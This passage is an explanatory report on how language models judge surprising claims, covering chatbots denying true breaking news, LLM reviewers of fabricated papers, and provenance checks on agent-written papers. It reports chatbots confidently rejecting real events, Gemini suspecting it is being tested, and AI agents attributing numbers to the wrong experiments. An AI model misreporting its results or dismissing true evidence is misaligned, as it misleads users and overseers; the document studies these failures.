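Models have little background knowledge against which to check false stories about obscure people. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike in Ukraine. The Danish military said that it had no such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story, according to Sadeghi. Denmark has F-16s, the name is common there, and instructors train foreign pilots, so nothing in the story looks impossible. By contrast, when NewsGuard asked about the well-documented massacre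 in Bucha, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

### Saying that the evidence is not in yet

When a claim is new and no evidence has appeared, the right answer is often that it is too early to tell. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give that answer. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them, split about equally among real, fake and ambiguous. The models judged each claim using evidence from up to three days before the event, up to the day itself, and up to three days after it.

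Human reviewers found that the earliest evidence alone could not settle 3,698 of the claims, or 84%, so the correct answer to those was "ambiguous". GPT-5.2 gave the right answer 81% of the time. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 84% but been wrong on every claim that the evidence did settle. On a measure that gives the three verdicts equal weight, GPT-5.2 scored 64 and that program would score about 30.

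Llama 3.3 70B was right only 24% of the time. Even if all its correct answers had been "ambiguous", they would cover only 1,041 of the 3,698 unsettled claims, so it must have called at least 72% of those claims real or fake. Three days after the event, its accuracy was 69%. It often gave a verdict without evidence, though it could use evidence reasonably well when there was some.

Xu and colleagues also scored the early answers against the final truth, which shows whether models can guess how a story will turn out. The best of the 18 models got 56% right. A model that followed the early evidence perfectly and otherwise answered "ambiguous" would get about 49%, because a third of the claims stayed ambiguous to the end. Plausibility therefore seems to have been a poor guide to which unsettled claims were true, and Xu and colleagues warn against treating a high early score as a sign of fact-checking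 skill.

### "That didn't happen"

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. New York time, a WIRED journalist asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. WIRED used the free, default versions of the first three, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

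Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and attributed the supposed confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also rejected the premise and suggested that any such reports came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Gemini answered correctly.

Like NPR's question about the monastery, this one assumed that a dramatic event had happened and asked why. Challenging the premise was right for the monastery but wrong here, because Maduro's capture was real. However, EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that viral photographs of him under guard were forgeries. A chatbot that believed or rejected everything it read about that morning would therefore have made mistakes.

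WIRED called the denials "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cut-off of September 2024, meaning its training data contained nothing newer. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disagreed. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly. The company is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames the software that decides whether a question needs a search, and calls the failure a product defect.

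Both explanations seem partly right. The event looked false to the model because of the cut-off, and without a search, nothing corrected the error. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore put less computing effort into the answer. This may have made things worse, since a doubtful question needs more effort.

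### Living in the wrong year

Google's Gemini 3 similarly rejected the correct year when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it in November 2025, a day before its release. Its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accused Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year. It also dismissed his repeated attempts to prove the date, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised.

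In February 2026, a user who read summaries of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning found that the model treated real search results as satire or simulation. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a question about who led the US Department of War, for which the search returned 2026 articles that mentioned a second Trump term. In its reasoning, the model wrote that this "screams alternate reality or satire". When another question included the current date, 12 February 2026, the model treated the date as further evidence that it was being tested. It still nearly always gave a reasonable answer, but only after devoting much of its effort to whether the scenario was hypothetical.

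This happens because a model's knowledge stops at its cut-off, while the world keeps changing. Suppose a government post has a 2% chance of changing hands each month. One month after the cut-off, a report of a new holder should have a prior probability of 2%. After 16 months, about the time between ChatGPT's cut-off and Maduro's capture, that prior should be 28%. A model that does not allow for the months since its cut-off will treat ordinary change as a sign of fabrication.

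Knowing the date corrects the prior only if the model believes the date and knows how much time has passed since its cut-off, and it may do neither. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing of any events from November 2023 onwards. When the prompt said its cut-off was in November 2023, the model correctly recalled a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. The stated cut-off can therefore be too early by up to a few months. Llama has the reverse problem, because its useful knowledge runs out long before its official cut-off.

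### How often do models reject true news?

The main part of Suzgun and colleagues' study provides the closest available measurement. For 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 150 multiple-choice questions a day from BBC stories in six languages and put them to the six chatbots with search on. Of the 12,600 answers, 88.1% were correct. Three language models classified the 1,497 errors by cause and attributed 123 to the chatbot overriding the evidence it had found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs.

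That is 8% of the errors and about 1% of all answers. The category includes faulty reasoning about stories the model accepted as well as rejections of true news. But the test could have hidden some rejections. Its questions took the events for granted and offered five answers, which left little room to deny that something had happened. The 581 retrieval failures might also include cases where a chatbot chose not to search, as ChatGPT apparently did on 3 January. Few events in the BBC's daily news are as surprising as the capture of a president, so the rate for such events could be much higher than 1%.

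With search off, accuracy fell from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, so background knowledge and a sense of what was likely still helped, even though the stories were newer than the models. Some questions were about older facts mentioned in a story, such as when a Turkish district was created, and these would have raised the score. The models are also less accurate when they have to write their own answers instead of choosing from options. In a separate one-day test, this lowered accuracy from 87% to about 71%.

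Every question gave the current date. Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7% of them correctly during the same two weeks in which its reasoning described the news of 2026 as a simulation. Such reasoning evidently seldom affected its answers, at least when it had search results and the question was worded as if the event had happened.

Outdated knowledge also causes less serious errors. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a benchmark that put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but they sometimes presented old rules and figures as current.

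A fairer test would mix true and false claims of the same kind. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) provides a suitable bank of 10,280 false facts, each with a true counterpart. Some are dated after the model's training cut-off, so it has no prior knowledge that contradicts them. Giving both versions to a model with search would measure how often it detects false news and how often it wrongly flags true news of the same kind.

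### Searching further

A model should search again when it finds a surprising claim, whether or not it is inclined to believe it, because a few independent reports can overcome a low prior. Suppose a model puts the probability that a foreign president has been captured since its cut-off at 1 in 10,000. One news page, with the factor of 95 from the earlier drug example, raises this to about 1%, so the model would be right to doubt a single page. A second independent report raises it to 47%, and a third to 99%.

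Claude's answer about Maduro followed this pattern. According to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first replied that this "hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025", then searched for recent developments, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events. Its doubt was reasonable, and by mentioning the cut-off it made clear why its own knowledge could not settle the question.

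The calculation assumes that the reports are independent, and propagandists try to make copied reports look independent. Sadeghi describes the Pravda network, about 150 Moscow-based sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week, most of them copied from Russian state media and similar outlets. If a president has been captured, a search should turn up statements from both governments and reports by journalists on the spot within hours, and their absence would be a good reason to keep doubting the claim. If the claim is that an unknown pilot has died, the search may turn up only copies of the original story. The best answer is then that no independent source has confirmed it.

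## Language models as reviewers of fabricated papers

A search can rarely confirm the results of a new experiment the way it can confirm the capture of a president, because usually only the authors have run the experiment. A reviewer has to judge such a paper mainly from its own text and tables, as John Carlisle did with the trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*. Several research groups have given language models this task. Some of the papers they used contained invented results, but most contained faulty reasoning. These are different problems, because a careful reader can find a wrong step in a proof by reading it, whereas invented results may be consistent with the rest of the paper.

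### Papers without experiments

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without running any experiments. Given a topic, the model made up results, drew figures from them and wrote the rest of the paper around them. The researchers also told it to make the paper persuasive by claiming extraordinary improvements, comparing the paper's method only with convenient rivals, adding showy statistics such as exact p-values, polishing the presentation, hiding a gap in a proof, or doing all of these at once.

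Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed each paper, and the researchers averaged their scores. To set a realistic pass mark, the researchers had the same three models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that accepted about 32% of submissions. They chose the mark that came closest to accepting the same share. They also tried a slightly lower mark, above which a real paper had at least a 50% chance of being accepted by human reviewers.

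| How the paper persuaded | Accepted | Accepted at the lower mark | o3 raised an integrity concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraordinary improvements | 67% | 82% | 38% |
| Convenient comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Showy statistics | 54% | 70% | 29% |
| Polished presentation | 44% | 59% | 28% |
| Hidden gap in a proof | 35% | 54% | 26% |
| All five | 52% | 69% | 51% |

Fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements did best, passing about twice as often as real submissions, although they were the least plausible. o3 raised concerns about them somewhat more often than about papers that used any other single method of fabrication. But reviewers also reward important results, and a large improvement is important if it is true. The models seem to have given more weight to that importance than to their doubts.

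Models often gave a passing score to papers they had flagged for integrity concerns. Judging from the published percentages, o3 flagged roughly 180 papers and still passed about a third of them. o4-mini passed about four in five, but it had flagged fewer than 30, so an entry such as "100%" is based on at most five papers. Two of the 18 percentages in this table fail a GRIM-style check because they match no whole number of papers. For instance, 71.9% of seven papers is impossible, since five of seven is 71.4%. These are probably ordinary slips.

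A review system could prevent this conflict by blocking acceptance after any integrity concern until a senior reviewer has looked at the paper, as Jiang and colleagues recommend. That works only if the concerns are reliable, so the team tested the models on 50 invented papers and 50 real ICLR submissions. Each model labeled every paper as supported or at risk of fabrication, once as part of a normal review and once as its only task.

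| Model | Within a review: caught | Within a review: false alarms | Only task: caught | Only task: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 81.6% | 44.9% | 98% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 8% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 12% |

When GPT-4.1 checked for fabrication as part of a review, it flagged no papers. When detection was the only task, o3 flagged almost every paper, and o4-mini flagged real papers more often than fabricated ones. The models differ mainly in how readily they flag papers, and much less in how well they distinguish fabricated papers from real ones. If 20 of 1,000 submissions were fabricated, o3 in its better set-up would flag about 16 of them and about 440 real papers, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

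The share of papers that passed rose from 28% to 44% when the integrity check was added to the review. Half of the papers in this test were real, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved.

The three reviewer models are from 2025 and could not search the literature or run code, so newer models with tools might do much better. No human reviewers read the invented papers, so it is unclear how many a conference would have accepted. A model wrote all the invented papers, and the reviewers may have flagged them because of its style rather than because the content was invented.

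The reviewers also had little to test in the papers. Nobody knows in advance how accurate a new method will be on a benchmark, just as nobody knows how a clinical trial will turn out, and a typical machine-learning paper has no equivalent of the baseline data that Carlisle could check.

### Faulty reasoning in real papers

A better-studied question is whether models can find honest mistakes. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 recent papers with 91 errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. It includes only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Of the 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated figures, and 18 are mismatches between numbers in different parts of a paper. The other nine concern statistics, materials or experimental design.

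The best of the ten models, o3, found about 19 of the 91 errors (21.1%), and only 6.1% of its flags were right. It flagged about four problems per paper, and nearly 300 of its flags in total were false alarms. SPOT counts a flag as false if it does not match an acknowledged error, so its scoring may miss some real errors that the models found. When specialists examined the flags from o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on two of the papers, they found only one real error that was missing from the list.

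Catching that one error is a good example of a plausibility check. The paper gave the surface area of a porous material as 1,606 square centimetres per gram instead of square metres. That would make its surface area thousands of times smaller than those of its close relatives, yet the authors did not remark on it. Gemini flagged the wrong unit. In the same paper, o3 wrongly reported a contradiction between an ideal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 and the 0.2 used in the experiments. As with the matchstick carrots, the figures looked wrong only to a reader who did not know what they measured. The first described the final mixture, and the second described the acid before mixing.

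Results also depended on the kind of error. With four attempts per paper, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures. Duplicated figures are the closest SPOT comes to fabrication, since someone without a real image may reuse an old one, and o3's skill at mathematics evidently did not carry over to finding them.

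Google's Paper Assistant Tool focuses on mathematics and computer science (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*). One agent divides the paper into sections and gives the harder ones more computing effort. Other agents examine each section closely, with the whole paper as context. A final agent merges their reports and uses web search to remove invented references and theorems.

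This design addresses a weakness of asking a model many times. Suppose each attempt lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of catching a critical error. Ten attempts would probably find the error, but a person would have to read through about 100 possible problems to identify it.

Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on 26 SPOT papers with 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%) from a single request, and the full tool, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper, the response to the single request treated a false statement about a class of mathematical spaces as true, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

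The researchers list SPOT's original best score, 21.1%, beside these results but warn that the scores are not directly comparable. Their grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, and the 21.1% covers all types of error, including the duplicated figures that o3 always missed. Much of the apparent progress since 2025 therefore comes from differences in which errors were included and how answers were graded. The gain from 16 to 26 is a fairer comparison because both results come from the same model on the same papers.

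A detection rate of 90% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The best available indication of that rate comes from a survey of authors who used earlier versions of the tool before submitting to two conferences. Over 90% of respondents found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other considered it mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors can find such a tool useful despite many false alarms because they know their own work and can dismiss a wrong objection quickly, which a reader who finds the paper through a search cannot do.

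### Mistakes planted by a model

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, tested models on a larger set of errors, which they planted in papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 identify a paper's main claims, then rewrite one or more passages so that one claim no longer held. The change had to be a conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text. They discarded any error that the same model could find again, which left 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's. After dropping papers that failed to compile and keeping one error per paper from each model, they had 713 test cases.

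Each of five models could name up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance. The table shows how often the planted error was among the first three or the first ten.

| Model | First three | First ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The scores are low partly because the researchers removed the easy errors. Human reviewers judged 110 of a sample of 118 errors to be valid. But the score does not penalise wrong guesses, so a model can raise it by making all ten guesses allowed.

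A model wrote these planted errors to look right, as invented data would. But they still break the paper's argument, so a careful enough reader can find them. If someone had instead changed an experiment's results and adjusted the argument to match, the paper might have been internally consistent.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, then asked it to remove doubtful flags. They checked 316 flags themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. These flags came from 60 papers that each had at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, so the papers were not typical. In a separate test, the system found 60% of 90 mistakes they had planted.

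Most of the confirmed mistakes were in formulas or explanations, but one was a factual claim that the model rejected using background knowledge. A 2018 paper described a dataset as containing 30 million pairs of texts. Without a search tool, the model flagged this figure as wrong and put the size at only about 0.3 million, and the human reviewer agreed. The case met both conditions for a successful plausibility check, because the dataset was known in its field and the figure was wrong by a factor of 100.

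### When almost every paper gets a flag

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access about roughly 34,000 published articles from eight journals. One question was whether the article contained "clear errors" in its research methods. Thelwall told the models to leave out anything they were unsure of.

Gemma 3 nevertheless reported clear errors in about 99% of the articles for which it gave a usable answer, GPT-OSS in 89% and DeepSeek R1 in 80%. The lowest rate for any one model on any one journal was 58%, for a humanities journal. Thelwall checked claims about 30 of the articles and found that some were wrong and others were right but concerned trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point. Only two claims plausibly identified clear errors of method, and both were too complex to settle.

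A flag this common provides almost no evidence of fabrication. Even if Gemma 3 flagged every fabricated article, its flag would raise the odds of fabrication by only about 1% (a factor of 1/0.99). A flag from GPT-OSS could raise them by at most 12%.

This would be true even if every complaint were correct. Bianchi and colleagues' system flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers it checked, and most of its flags seem to have been right. Genuine papers contain many small mistakes, as the statcheck results also showed. Detecting fabrication requires knowing which mistakes are more common in fabricated studies than in genuine ones.

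In the main part of Thelwall's study, the models had to say whether articles had been retracted. They recognised only 12% to 18% of 161 widely discussed retracted articles, but wrongly called an article retracted in about 0.1% of their answers on the published set. The three models tended to recognise the same retractions, so they were probably recalling news about the retractions, not judging the science. Their explanations were often wrong even when the verdict was right, and one false verdict came with a detailed retraction notice from a journal that had not published the article.

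### Numbers that do not match their table

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) measured how fabricated tables look in papers about language technology, without asking a model for its opinion. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers with made-up results, using the abstracts of real papers to keep the subjects and comparisons realistic. They then compared these with 1,012 recent papers by human authors.

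They make two versions of each results table. One keeps the title, headings and row labels but replaces every number with a placeholder. The other keeps only the numbers, split into single digits. A language model can easily imitate the words, since papers in one field use the same headings and method names. Making up numbers that look like they came from real measurements is harder.

An older language model, GPT-2, then reads each version and gives a probability to each token based on the ones before it. These probabilities yield a measure called perplexity:

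perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability GPT-2 gave to the token that came next. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. A high perplexity means the text was hard to predict.

The last step compares the two versions of the same table. Suppose, for illustration, that the words have a perplexity of 20 and the digits 60. The difference is 40, which the researchers compress to log(1 + 40), or about 3.7. Another table with values of 20 and 25 would score log(1 + 5), or about 1.8. The researchers compare versions of the same table because an unusual subject makes the whole table hard to predict, whoever wrote it. Fabricated papers tended to have the larger difference, with predictable headings and less predictable digits.

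TAB-AUDIT also measures simpler properties of the numbers. The fabricated tables repeated values more often, had more columns in ascending or descending order, and used fewer decimal places. Human authors' tables more often contained numbers related by arithmetic, such as two scores and the difference between them. The fabricated digits were harder for GPT-2 to predict even though they were more regular. It isn't obvious why, so the mismatch may not have exactly the cause that Huang and colleagues propose. The program takes the median of each measurement over all the tables in a paper, and a classifier combines the medians into one score.

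The researchers set TAB-AUDIT's threshold to flag about 5% of human authors' papers. On new papers by GPT-4o, the best version caught 93.3% of the fabrications, with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. On papers by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training the classifier, the false-alarm rate was the same but the detection rate fell to 21.8%. If 20 of 1,000 papers were fabricated, TAB-AUDIT would catch about 19 of them if GPT-4o had written them and about four if GPT-5.2 had, with about 53 false alarms in either case.

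The classifier still ranked a random GPT-5.2 paper as more suspicious than a random human-written one 88% of the time. Three doctoral students in computer science scored 66% on the same measure when they judged 50 single tables without the rest of the paper. They had less information than the classifier, which used every table in a paper, but the result suggests that fabricated tables look real even to people who know the field.

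This method detects machine-made tables, which is not quite the same as detecting fabricated ones. All of the machine-written papers in the test were fabricated, and the researchers assumed the human ones were genuine. The results don't show how TAB-AUDIT would classify numbers invented by a person, or a paper by an AI agent that had run its experiments. GPT-2 also contains very little information about what results are plausible in the field. Its role is closer to that of the digit tests used to detect fabrication in the radiation-biology notebooks than to a judgment based on background knowledge.

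### Real numbers in the wrong place

AI agents now run experiments as well as write papers, which creates a kind of false claim that is especially hard to spot. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. The benchmark's organisers had published every agent's working files, so the researchers could look for the source of each number.

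They labelled 256 numbers by hand, of which 211 were actual results. The files supported 158 of these. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no source there. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values attributed to the wrong experiment, measure or run.

One agent reported an average error of 0.045 that was really the standard deviation from another experiment. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum circuit, but the only matching entry in its files was a timing of 1.57 seconds. Neither GRIM nor statcheck would flag such numbers unless they happened to conflict with others in the paper. Checking plausibility helps little, because a value from a neighbouring experiment is usually about the right size. A simple search for the number in the agent's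 files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims, because the number did appear there.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that checks where each number in a paper comes from. It finds every entry in the result files that matches the number, then counts how many words the entry's label shares with the sentence or table cell where the number appears. It repeats the search with slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 in place of 0.4583, and certifies the claim only if the original number has a better match than any of the altered ones. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 were correct. But it failed to certify about half of the supported claims in the sample, so a missing certificate is not a sign of error.

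They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries. The model caught 64% of the unsupported claims, rejecting all six numbers that had no source but accepting 19 of the 47 claims that came from the wrong source. It wrongly rejected about 5% of the supported claims. This is far better than the reviewers in BadScientist did, and much of the model's success came from having the files, just as Carlisle found far more false data when he had a spreadsheet.

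A judge with access to the files still has to set a threshold. The benchmark's official judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, read each paper and its files and passed 21 of the 135 submissions on integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions by the same rules. It passed 12, while the official judge had passed six of the same 30. They did not determine which judge was more accurate.

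Human researchers also mislead readers with real numbers. Mo and colleagues describe a project that compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their original plans. The trial researchers had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without disclosing it. All of those results could be accurate, and readers could tell only by checking the plans that the outcomes were added later.

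### How the checks compare

The next table compares the main detection results and includes the rule from Carlisle's audit that flags a trial when the groups' starting characteristics have a p-value below 0.01. The last column is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that something is wrong.

| Check | What it examines | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Factor |
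| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, within a review | Whole paper | 82% | 45% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | Whole paper | 24% | 12% | 2 |
| TAB-AUDIT on GPT-4o's papers | Tables | 93% | 5% | 17 |
| TAB-AUDIT on GPT-5.2's papers | Tables | 22% | 5% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | One number and the agent's files | 64% | 5% | 13 |
| Baseline p-value rule | Patients' characteristics | 16% | 3% | 6 |

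The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking, and GPT-4.1's figures rest on 12 correct flags and six false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, the weakest flags come from models that judged a whole paper by reading it. The stronger checks compare numbers with something specific, such as the surrounding table, the underlying files, or the distribution that random assignment should produce. The p-value rule misses most false trials, but its flags are evidence about three times as strong as o3's.

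There is no comparable figure for an expert who simply reads papers. Carlisle reported how many trials he judged false, but nobody knows how many false ones he missed.

### Raw data and the forensic programs

Language models can now generate raw measurements as well as summary tables, and some of these fail obvious physical checks. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) describes electrical measurements invented by a model. Real readings differ from Ohm's law, which links voltage and current, by around a thousandth of an ohm. The invented data had passed as real based on their general statistics, but they differed from Ohm's law by only about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms. No instrument is that precise, and the difference probably came from rounding in a computer's arithmetic. The researchers ran this check themselves, so it is not evidence that a language model would think of it.

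A more careful forger can add realistic noise. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot can calculate believable data from basic equations, and that a published paper usually shows only five to ten datasets out of hundreds or thousands. Changing a few key points in a genuine file is even harder to detect, because nearly all the data are real.

Language models have shown that they can find faulty steps in proofs and, occasionally, a wildly wrong figure or unit. As general reviewers, the models of 2025 failed to separate invented results from real ones at a useful false-alarm rate. No published test seems to have had a model run GRIM, SPRITE or Carlisle's method with code, or judge raw patient data with genuine datasets for comparison, so we don't know whether a current model could do Carlisle's job with a spreadsheet and a few programs.

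Existing programs can do the arithmetic. Working out what each number measures is harder, and misreading this caused several of GRIM's false alarms. The methods section usually gives these details in ordinary sentences, which statcheck and similar programs cannot interpret. A language model could read them and pass the right numbers to the program. But o3 misread such a detail when it confused two acid concentrations, so a test would need to include honest papers with odd-looking numbers as well as fabricated ones.

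## Can plausibility checking be trained?

Most language models in these tests had no special training in spotting false documents, and warnings in the prompt often made them reject true documents as well. Since 2023, researchers have tried to teach the skill through further training on mixtures of true and false text. The training is useful only if the model still accepts true documents, especially those that correct its mistakes.

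### Telling altered passages from genuine ones

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave a model questions that people had typed into Google, with five retrieved passages for each. In some passages, a program had replaced the correct answer with a random name of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan. The researchers trained FiD, a question-answering system built on Google's T5 model, to simultaneously answer the question and label each passage as genuine or altered. For comparison, they asked GPT-3.5 to find the altered passages without training it for the task.

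They also made a harder set by having GPT-4 rewrite passages so that they no longer supported the correct answer. For this set, they trained the detector on similar rewrites by GPT-3.5. The table covers tests in which a quarter of the passages were false. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision, which is the share of flagged passages that were false.

| Detector | Swapped names: caught | Swapped names: false alarms | GPT-4 rewrites: caught | GPT-4 rewrites: false alarms |
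| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiD, trained | 65% | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 51% | 36% | 50% | 47% |

GPT-3.5 did little better than chance on the rewrites. The trained detector's flags are far better evidence than those of the models that reviewed invented papers. If 20 of 1,000 passages had swapped names, the detector would catch 13 and wrongly flag about nine others.

However, the detector probably did not do this by knowing the answers. Without any passages, FiD answered only 14.7% of the questions correctly, and it labelled each passage separately, so it could not compare one with another. It may instead have noticed traces of the editing. In one example, the program replaced Roy Raymond, the founder of Victoria's Secret, with Patrick Denham, but left "his wife Gaye Raymond" later in the sentence. Hong and colleagues found such mismatches in 27.5% of a sample of swapped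 passages. They found none in the GPT-4 rewrites, but GPT-4 had written all of the false passages there and none of the genuine ones, so the detector could have learned to recognise machine writing.

Detection improved the answers only modestly. With 35% of passages altered, FiD's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 36.4%, and with no altered passages it stayed at 63%. When the researchers gave the detector's labels to GPT-3.5, its accuracy with 35% of passages altered rose from 24.2% to 28.6%, which was worse than the 36.8% it scored with no passages.

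### Rewarding the remembered answer

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a later method, Knowledgeable-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to fall back on its background knowledge when a document misleads it. The model writes several answers to a question, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more likely.

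The method has three kinds of training example. In the first, the model sees only the question and answers from memory. In the second, it sees the question and a document. The third uses the same question and document, but the scored answer is one the model wrote from memory in the first. If that answer was right, the model learns to give it even when it sees the document.

Suppose the document is false, and the model writes four answers from memory, three of them right, and four with the document, one of them right. The method pools all eight and gives each answer a score:

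score = (its reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so when half the answers are right, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Right answers therefore score +1 and wrong ones −1, and the model shifts towards its remembered answer. If the document is true, all four answers written with it might be right, but only one of the four remembered ones. The three wrong answers would then score about −1.3 each, and the model would shift towards the document. Answers written with the document are also scored against each other, which gives documents some extra weight.

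Most training documents are more useful than the model's memory, so remembered answers would usually score worse than answers based on the documents, and the model might stop giving them at all. To prevent this, the method also multiplies the negative scores of remembered answers by a factor between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training. On one dataset the factor fell to 0.01 within eight steps, which would shrink a penalty of −1.3 to −0.013. The model still gets full credit when its memory is right, but this part of the scoring barely penalizes it when its memory is wrong.

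The main tests use ConFiQA, a benchmark with true and false documents. Both kinds appeared equally often in training. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on questions whose false documents contain several false facts.

| Training | True document | False document | True document, memory wrong | False document, memory right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% | 8% | 60% | 20% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 77% | 20% | 72% | 47% |
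| Knowledgeable-R1 | 76% | 37% | 69% | 80% |

The last two columns cover the cases that matter most for a plausibility check. "Memory" in those columns means the untrained model's closed-book answer. The 60% is calculated from the other published figures. With this method, the model kept a correct answer against a false document 33 percentage points more often than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it scored three points lower when a true document corrected it.

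The paper's abstract reports no loss when documents are accurate. This is true relative to the untrained model, but ordinary reinforcement learning did better on true documents in several tests, by up to 4.3 points with a Llama model. On the questions in the table, Knowledgeable-R1 gives more right answers overall only if at least about one document in ten is false. The researchers removed this disadvantage by doubling the weight of the second kind of example. Accuracy was then 78.0% with true documents and 32.7% with false ones, both better than ordinary reinforcement learning. This version therefore seems more suitable for ordinary search results.

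Most of the benefit came from the imbalance. When the researchers stopped adjusting the penalty, the 80% in the last column fell to 52%, while the 69% beside it rose to 73%. The model had become more likely to stick with its memory, and on this benchmark doing so was right far more often than wrong.

### Arguing for and against a document

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the goal "situated faithfulness", or answering correctly whether the document is right or wrong. They trained a model to reason about whether to trust its memory or the document, rather than rewarding only the final answer. The model first writes one answer from memory and one from the document. It then writes how confident it is in its own answer and why, checks the document against the facts behind that answer, and chooses between the two answers.

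The model generates its own training data. When its answer to a question is wrong, the researchers give it a true document and ask it to explain why the document is right. They then falsely tell it that the document is wrong and its own answer is right, and ask it to explain why. This produces two arguments about the same document, a better one that leads to the truth and a worse one that leads away from it. When the model's answer is right, they produce a pair in the same way, and the better argument defends that answer. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to make the better argument in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

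The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on six question sets, including ClashEval, with a true and a false document for each question. The figures below are simple averages across the six sets.

| How the model used the document | Correct with a true document | Correct with a false document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered from it directly | 92% | 10% |
| Kept its own answer if confident enough | 74% | 43% |
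| Reasoned about both answers, untrained | 80% | 27% |
| Reasoned about both answers, trained | 82% | 42% |

The model follows the same procedure in the last two rows, so the difference between them is the effect of training. Accuracy rose on both true and false documents, which could not happen if the model had only become more likely to call documents false. The trained model also matched the simple confidence rule on false documents and beat it by eight points on true ones.

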